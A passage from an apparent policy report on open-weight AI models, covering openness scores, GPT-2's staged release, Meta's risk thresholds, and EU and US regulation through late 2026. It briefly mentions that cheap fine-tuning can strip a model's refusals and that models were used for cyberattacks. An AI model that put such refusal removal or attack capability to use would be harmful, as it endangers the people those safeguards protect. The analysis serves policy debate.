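In mid-November 2026, 14 entries shared the top score of 89. All came from research organisations (the Allen Institute, IFM and the Swiss AI Initiative). They earned 16 of the 18 points and lost two because their data licences require attribution. Nvidia was next with 83 for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, after sharing a substantial part of its data. A developer that publishes weights under a permissive licence and discloses nothing else gets six points, or a score of 33. Artificial Analysis (2025) names gpt-oss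 as a prominent model of roughly this type and says that developers release data and methods much less often than weights.

The European Open Source AI Index, which scores models on a different set of criteria, also ranked the Allen Institute and the Swiss AI Initiative near the top in August 2026. Both indexes therefore place the same two groups among those that publish the most, but neither shows what share of all open releases include data.

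These models also reach fewer people than their number suggests. Linåker and colleagues cite research in which 1% of the models on Hugging Face accounted for 99% of downloads, and Smith and colleagues say that fully open projects are typically used less than large companies' models. More capable models tend to have more of their components closed, according to data that Qiu and colleagues present.

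Alliance membership is a poor guide to how much a company discloses. IBM and Meta founded the AI Alliance together, but they scored very differently on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies on what they reveal about their main models. In December 2025, IBM scored 95 out of 100 and Meta scored 31, down from 60 the year before.

### From GPT-2 to the Partnership on AI

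OpenAI made the best-known early attempt to hold back a language model. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion weights, but published only a version with 124 million. It feared that people would use the full model to write fake news and spam or to impersonate others. It released a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

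The stages gave outside researchers time to measure what each larger version added. In a Cornell University study, people rated the credibility of the models' texts out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the version with 355 million weights, 6.72 for the one with 774 million and 6.91 for the full model. The last step added little, and OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. A staged release protects people only until somebody else publishes an equivalent. Two recent Brown University graduates had published their own copy of the full model in August, so the delay had lost much of its effect by the time OpenAI released the original.

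The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016, turned this approach into general advice. In October 2023 it published guidance that gives developers a list of recommended precautions based on how capable their model is and how they plan to release it. For frontier models, it recommended starting with staged or restricted access and considering open release only after becoming confident that the risks were under control. It accepted open release of less capable models with suitable precautions.

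The guidance set no measurable threshold, and nobody checks whether developers follow it. The Partnership became a founding member of the AI Alliance six weeks later, but the alliance didn't require other members to adopt the guidance. Under such advice, even a short delay can count as a staged release. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service for 11 days before releasing the weights, while GPT-2's staged release lasted almost nine months.

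### The Seoul commitments and Meta's thresholds

Governments obtained a firmer promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies agreed to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it, to define the level of severe risk they would consider intolerable, and to publish their approach by February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Each company sets its own level, and the commitments aren't legally binding.

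A company that applies these rules consistently will be stricter about open models, because it can't count on server filters or trained refusals once the weights are public.

IBM and Meta were the only founding members of the AI Alliance to sign the commitments in Seoul. Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral, which later joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, also signed, and Nvidia signed afterwards. Z.AI signed under its earlier name, Zhipu, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not sign. Not every signatory published a policy. In December 2025, METR counted 12 companies that had, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon but not IBM, Mistral or Z.AI. Z.AI co-wrote its framework for open-weight models in 2026.

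Meta's policy, published in February 2025 in time for the Seoul deadline, is the most relevant to open release because Meta was then the best-known American developer of open models. It describes catastrophic scenarios, such as a model breaking into a well-protected corporate network by itself, or helping people with little skill make known biological weapons. Meta then places each model at one of three levels.

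| Risk level | What the model would do | What Meta would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | Uniquely enable someone to carry out a scenario | Stop developing it |
| High | Help significantly, but not enough to carry out the scenario | Not release it, and limit access to a core research team |
| Moderate | Not help significantly | Release it with suitable precautions |

Meta's highest level tests marginal risk because it applies only when a model "uniquely" enables an attack. If another available model already enabled the same attack, Meta's model would not meet that condition, so another developer could weaken Meta's limit by releasing a dangerous model first. The network scenario is also no longer remote, since OpenAI's models have taken over AISI's hardened but undefended test network.

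### Who tests for danger before an open release

Pre-release risk tests are harder to count than datasets because the main measures of openness don't require them. The Model Openness Framework requires test results but lets the developer choose the tests, so a model could reach Class I, the framework's most open class, even if nobody had tested whether it helps with cyberattacks. The Open Source Initiative treats safety as a separate discussion.

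In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, assessed seven leading developers. It found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind ran substantive tests for dangers such as biological and cyber attacks. The other four included Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu, the three developers in the group best known for open weights. The sample is small and more than a year old. OpenAI published its worst-case tests of gpt-oss a month after the assessment. For Kimi K3, the most detailed public cyber tests came from the British and American governments.

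### Who has held back an open release

Developers have delayed or withheld open models for safety reasons several times.

| Model | What the developer did | Reason it gave | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI held back the full model | Fake news, spam and impersonation | It released the model after almost nine months |
| Voicebox, 2023 | Meta described this speech model but kept it private | Possible misuse | Meta kept the weights private |
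| Llama 2 34B, 2023 | Meta released the other sizes without it | Too little time to test its safety | Meta released only a coding version |
| WizardLM-2, 2024 | Microsoft researchers withdrew it soon after release | They had forgotten a required test for toxic answers | Users had already copied it |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | OpenAI postponed the release in July | More safety tests | It released the models on 5 August |

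These cases show that developers sometimes act on safety concerns, but they are weak evidence that any group's rules made them do so. All but the gpt-oss delay happened before the Seoul summit, and OpenAI tested gpt-oss under its own policy, first published in December 2023, five months before the summit. When Sam Altman announced the delay, he pointed out that a release is irreversible. The delay lasted only a few weeks, whereas WizardLM-2's developer discovered a missing test only after the model's release.

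It is harder to tell whether Meta kept Muse Spark private for safety reasons. Zuckerberg had warned in 2025 that safety concerns would limit what Meta released openly, but Meta also had commercial reasons to keep a competitive model private. To know whether safety was the reason, outsiders would need to know what risk level Meta assigned to the model and whether it would have published the weights if the risk had been lower.

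## Influence on laws and government policy

Developers mostly decide for themselves which model weights to publish, but a government can override that decision. Companies that support open models have lobbied against such intervention since at least 2023, and neither the European Union nor the United States has banned open-weight models. The lobbying may be the reason, or officials may have decided against a ban for reasons of their own.

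A group has a strong claim to have influenced a decision if:

1. it asked for the change before officials made it;
2. the text or decision then moved its way;
3. officials credit the request, or successive drafts adopt it;
4. no other cause explains the change as well.

Much lobbying happens in private, so a lack of public credit is only weak evidence that an alliance had no influence. The hardest part is usually showing that the alliance caused a policy change, because several companies, researchers and politicians often want the same change at once.

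| Decision | Who asked first? | Did it go their way? | Did officials credit them? | Other likely causes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU exemptions, 2023 | GitHub, Hugging Face and others | Yes, except for the most capable models | Not by name | France and Germany wanted to protect their own developers |
| US Commerce Department report, 2024 | IBM, Meta, Hugging Face and others | Yes | It cites comments from both sides | Research on marginal risk |
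| Veto of California's SB 1047, 2024 | The AI Alliance and many others | Yes | Only for earlier amendments | Opposition from OpenAI and members of Congress |
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | IBM, Meta, Hugging Face and others | Yes | Not by name | DeepSeek's success |
| Open models left out of US safety tests, 2026 | Signatories of the July letter, in part | Yes | No | Existing policy, competition with China |

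None of these decisions meets all four conditions.

### The EU's exemptions for open models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, had no special rule for open-source AI. In February 2023 Thomas Dohmke, then GitHub's chief executive, asked in Brussels for open-source developers to be exempt. The European Parliament added an exemption to its version that June. In July GitHub, Hugging Face and four other organisations published a paper asking the negotiators to keep and improve it.

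The Parliament and the member states agreed on the main terms of the EU AI Act on 8 December 2023, three days after the AI Alliance launched. The alliance, which Hugging Face helped found, therefore came too late to matter much. GitHub is more likely to have influenced the law, because it lobbied before the Parliament acted. But France, Germany and Italy had opposed binding rules for general-purpose models that November, and France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Their opposition explains the lighter treatment of models at least as well as GitHub's lobbying does.

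The final EU AI Act exempts open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk, do something the Act prohibits, or have to tell people that they are dealing with AI. It also exempts developers of open general-purpose models from some paperwork, unless the model has "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models.

| Duty | Closed model | Open model | Any model with systemic risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
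| Technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with copyright | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tests for systemic risks, and measures to reduce them | No | No | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity protection | No | No | Yes |

The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Engineers estimate this number with a simple formula:

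operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens.

Amazon's Ergo uses 55 billion weights per token, so it would exceed the threshold if Amazon trained it on more than about 30 trillion tokens, which is plausible for a large recent model. Developers of open frontier models therefore have almost the same duties in Europe as developers of closed ones.

Even less capable models qualify for the exemption only if the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the model. Commission guidelines from July 2025 exclude licences that restrict companies above a certain number of users or require separate commercial agreements. Llama's licence would not qualify, and those of Kimi K3 and Ergo probably wouldn't either.

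A developer that qualifies avoids having to prepare two sets of documents, which is a small reward for giving up control over who can sell access to its model. In the game that Qiu and colleagues analysed, this combination of a strict definition and a small penalty leads developers to stop trying to qualify.

### The Commerce Department's report

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the US Commerce Department to study powerful models whose weights are widely available. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked for public comments in February 2024 and received more than 300. IBM, Meta and Hugging Face were among the companies that argued for openness.

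The agency published its report on 30 July 2024. It advised the government not to restrict open weights yet, but to do three things:

1. collect evidence about what open models can do and how people misuse them;
2. compare the evidence with warning signs chosen in advance;
3. act if the risks become serious enough, possibly by restricting access to weights.

This was close to what the companies wanted, and the report cites comments from both supporters and critics of open release. But the agency had published no earlier draft, so we can't tell whether the comments changed its position. Its reasoning relied heavily on marginal risk, an idea Kapoor and colleagues had developed, so an official who had read only their paper could have reached the same conclusion.

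The report was also a conditional victory, because it left open the possibility of restrictions and based its case against them on evidence available in 2024. President Trump revoked the order behind the study in January 2025, before the government had built the monitoring system that the agency recommended.

### California's SB 1047

California came closer to a binding rule. SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage.

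The AI Alliance, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. The table lists the opponents' main objections with replies from Wiener and other supporters.

| Objection | Reply |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody can shut down copies on other people's machines | The amended bill required this only for copies that the developer controls |
| Developers would be liable for what others do to their models | Anyone who spends $10 million or more on fine-tuning becomes responsible for the new version |
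| Computing power is a poor measure of danger | It only decides which models need a safety plan, and the cost limit spares universities and start-ups |
| Companies would stop publishing weights | Safer open models would attract more developers, as the law professor Lawrence Lessig argued |

The reply about shutdown is convincing, but the one about liability is weaker because removing a model's refusals costs far less than $10 million. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care against such cheap changes, and for a sufficiently dangerous model this might have meant keeping the weights private. The underlying disagreement was whether that would be a fault in the bill. Its supporters wanted developers to hold back any model they couldn't make reasonably safe, while many opponents thought the danger too speculative to justify doing so.

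Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he wrote that it could give people a false sense of security by covering only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. His argument resembles the objection about computing power, but he didn't mention open source there. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California had urged him to veto the bill.

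The amendments are better evidence of influence than the veto. Wiener narrowed the shutdown duty and added the fine-tuning limit after open-source developers complained, and he publicly acknowledged their concerns. This is evidence of influence by the broad open-source community rather than by the AI Alliance in particular.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that Wiener also wrote. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents, whether their models are open or closed. It doesn't require a shutdown switch or forbid a dangerous release.

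### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration went from tolerating open models to encouraging them. Its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 said that the United States needed leading open models "founded on American values" and that developers should decide whether to release their weights. It told agencies to help researchers and start-ups get computing power and to promote open models among small businesses.

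IBM, Meta and Hugging Face had asked for support of this kind in a public consultation that closed in March and drew more than 10,000 comments. The plan does not credit them. Senior officials already favoured such support when the companies asked for it. DeepSeek's success that January had given the government its own strong reason to want American open models, and Vice President JD Vance had defended open-source AI before taking office.

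Under the plan, the government was also to study Chinese models for censorship and propaganda. The plan supported American open models specifically, and the distinction between American and Chinese models became much more important in 2026.

### What officials considered in July 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on testing frontier models. It asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release, according to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026). The programme was voluntary, and the order left officials to work out which models the programme would cover.

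Moonshot then announced Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 21 July that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, though Axios pointed out that the government did not yet have detailed safety standards for American models. Bessent also raised the possibility of sanctioning Chinese companies that had illegally copied American models through distillation. CyberScoop's *Microsoft, tech companies throw weight behind spread of open-source AI* reported that the administration had considered an executive order restricting Americans' access to Chinese open models.

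The threat was therefore real, but it isn't clear how close officials came to acting, and none of these reports included a draft order. CyberScoop notes that the administration had already moved from no restrictions to voluntary tests and then to export controls on an Anthropic model, so companies had reason to think its policy could change again quickly.

### What the July letter conceded and asked for

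The letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" appeared on 24 July with 25 signatories, by Constantin's count. Microsoft closed the list after more than 270 organisations had signed.

The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that unlawful copying of closed models was a legitimate concern. They asked policymakers to:

- give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power;
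- invest in shared datasets, tools and tests;
- avoid "premature restrictions" on open models;
- deal with unlawful copying through narrow legal and commercial remedies, without restricting distillation in general;
- base protections on "real and demonstrated harms".

The request about demonstrated harms has the largest consequences. Waiting for evidence is sensible for most products, since a regulator can then order a recall. But if the first proof that an open-weight model helps people make biological weapons is an attack, the government can restrict only later models, not the one the attacker used. The signatories could reply that officials who act on speculation will block many harmless models, and GPT-2 shows that early fears can be exaggerated. But while the letter supports "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation", it offers no way to identify the exceptions and sets no capability level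 above which a developer should delay release.

Four days later, Willison notes, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies made a different request, asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The group included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

### Anthropic's proposals

In his reply of 27 July, Amodei rejected a ban on open-weight models. He was most worried that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for war or repression. Such a government could train a model in secret and give it only to its army, so a rule about open weights wouldn't help. He also feared that criminals would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but banning American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't stop them.

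| Question | The open letter | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban open weights? | No | No |
| Test models before release? | Supports evaluation, but asks for no legal duty | Mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed |
| Act against distillation? | Only against unlawful copying, by narrow means | Yes, against large-scale operations, by narrow means |
| Chips | More computing power for American start-ups and researchers | No powerful chips or chipmaking equipment for China |

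The argument for chip controls assumes that China can't make enough advanced chips itself, so its developers need American ones to overtake American models. Amodei supports action on distillation for a similar reason, since copying lets a developer achieve more with the chips it has. Both measures would also slow the companies that publish the strongest open-weight models, so Anthropic has a commercial interest in them, even though neither mentions open weights.

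To avoid waiting for demonstrated harm, the testing proposal would require developers to test capable models for cyber, biological and alignment risks before releasing them. The results would determine whether a particular open model was too dangerous. Models from most start-ups and universities would be exempt because they are less capable.

Amodei accepts that the tests would work only if other countries, including China, required them too. He thinks China might agree because biological weapons also threaten it, but this is the least certain part of the proposal. If only the United States required tests, American developers would have to wait while foreign ones could publish immediately, and criminals could download the foreign models. Tests in the United States alone would still keep the most capable American models out of criminals' hands, which matters as long as American developers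 are ahead. The statement doesn't specify the capability threshold or what result should stop a release, so it is hard to estimate how many open models the rule would affect.

Axios reports that Anthropic had already endorsed a more specific proposal in Massachusetts, a version of a state bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. On 21 July OpenAI endorsed a weaker version without these provisions.

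### What governments did from August to December

| Date in 2026 | Decision or proposal | Latest position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 August | The European Commission gains the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | In force, but models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| 4 August | The White House leaves open-weight models out of its safety tests | Rules for the tests still unpublished in mid-October |
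| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord on controls and audits | Voluntary |
| October | The US Department of Homeland Security orders civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products | Ordered |
| October | China proposes export controls on advanced AI | Draft |
| 18 November | Reuters reports that US officials may make companies disclose their use of Chinese models | Under discussion |
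| 19 November | The US Commerce Department's limits on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad take effect | In force, with a deadline of 17 February 2027 for some operators |
| 20 November | Two House committee chairs propose banning Chinese models from federal systems | A recommendation, not law |

The EU's rules have the clearest penalties. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer could be fined for publishing the weights of a model with systemic risk without running the required tests, while the United States requires no tests.

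### Open models left out of American tests

On 4 August White House officials met staff from Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. The officials said the government would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through safety tests*. The government would therefore ask to test only closed models, which developers can still withdraw after release, unlike open-weight models.

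Accounts of the meeting differ on whether the exemption covers foreign models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes an exemption for models from American companies, while the Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that it covers Chinese ones too. The administration still hadn't published the official text when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October, so neither account could be checked against it. The difference may be small in practice, since the programme is voluntary and Moonshot would not have to submit a model before release in either case.

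The decision came 11 days after the letter, and Reuters called it a win for supporters such as Nvidia. But the signatories hadn't asked for this exemption in the letter, and they had praised evaluation. Nvidia may have asked for more in private. The White House gave another explanation in November, when an official said that strong support for open-weight models was the administration's "clear and long-standing policy", according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. The 2025 Action Plan supports that claim, although the restrictions that officials considered in July do not.

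The best evidence of influence concerns one signatory, Jensen Huang. In November, Nvidia's board reinstated him as chief executive after he had resigned over a personal scandal. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Trump and Vance had intervened, partly because they saw Huang as the protector of American open-weight models. If this is right, Huang mattered a great deal to the White House, but the episode doesn't show that the other 270 signatories did.

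Other decisions suggest that the letter's influence was limited. In August the White House published a list of 15 technologies critical to national security. It included crypto but not open-weight AI, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*. The letter's signatories had asked for computing power and shared datasets, which cost money, but Reuters could name only "a few steps" the administration had taken to help American open models, among them public statements by its technology adviser, Michael Kratsios.

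Anthropic had less success on testing policy. The government's tests remained voluntary and excluded open models, the opposite of what Amodei wanted. On the day of the meeting, five Democratic senators asked Trump to work with Congress on permanent testing for the most advanced American models. They worried that unpredictable limits on American systems would make Chinese ones look cheaper and easier to use.

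The September accord didn't fill the gap. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), its signatories promised internal controls, outside audits and monitoring of their models during training and use. But a developer can't monitor an open-weight model that runs on somebody else's machine. On 4 October Trump announced a federal task force, due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (by about 1 February 2027).

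### Congress and Chinese models

The July letter defended open weights in general, but members of Congress increasingly treated American and Chinese models differently. In April 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees began investigating American companies that use Chinese models. The chairs also asked whether companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

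Their report came out on 20 November. Airbnb used Alibaba's models for customer support, and the company behind Cursor had built its main model on a Moonshot model. DoorDash, which signed the July letter, used several families of Chinese models. Smalley (2026) says in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies' uses ranged from coding to taking inventory.

The chairs compared these models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which many small American carriers bought because it was cheap. Congress later created a $5 billion programme to replace Chinese equipment. In the foreword, House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that models will be even harder to remove, because people can modify and rename them until nobody remembers where they came from.

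The comparison is only partly right. Airbnb says it uses Chinese models only through approved American hosts, whose copies would still work if Beijing stopped all cooperation. But a company that has built its products around Kimi would need time to replace it if a later version became closed or more expensive. A model may also contain flaws that ordinary tests don't find.

The evidence on cyberattacks is more worrying. According to the report, an American developer found in September that Z.AI's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The report also cites public accounts that somebody broke into several South Korean banks in the autumn using a Chinese open-source hacking tool and a DeepSeek model. These cases weaken the claim that nobody has demonstrated serious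 harm from open weights. They don't support a ban on American companies using the models, because the attackers weren't American companies.

The chairs made 12 recommendations. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that they want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure such as power grids. They also want American developers of open-weight models to get more computing power. The signatories of the July letter had asked for something similar, but the chairs cite competition with China as their reason, and they began their investigation three months before the letter.

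The Trump administration was considering a milder measure that would require companies such as Airbnb to say on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The Treasury and the White House's science office had discussed the plan, but it wasn't clear whether it had much support. Disclosure would let customers and politicians put pressure on companies without making the models illegal.

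### Limits on computing power

The Commerce Department's November rule may affect open models more than any other American measure, though it doesn't mention them. It covers data centres outside China that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered there. Some operators that already do this must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

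Z.AI had expected to release its next major model, GLM-5.5, in November, but a source told Reuters that the restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that losing all foreign computing power could stretch the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. These are early claims from unnamed people. The effect will also differ between companies, as Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres, while Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on Chinese chips, according to Paul Triolo, a consultant who spoke to VOA.

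The rule matches the tighter chip controls that Anthropic had requested long before November. But the United States has restricted chip exports to China since 2022, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* links the new rule to the Nvidia scandal, which had drawn attention to chip smuggling. Anthropic's lobbying may have helped, but these other factors are enough to explain the decision. Officials also repeated the closed developers' accusations about distillation but had not punished any Chinese AI company for it by 18 November.

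China may itself restrict its open models. In October it proposed export controls on AI models trained on "important data" that either have at least two trillion weights or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* names Kimi K3 as an example of a model that large. The draft excludes technology that is already public and offers automatic licences for exports of open-source AI, so Kimi's developer, Moonshot, could probably keep publishing weights. But if Beijing adopts the licensing system, it could later make those licences harder to get, and American companies that rely on new versions of Kimi or Qwen would have no say in the decision.
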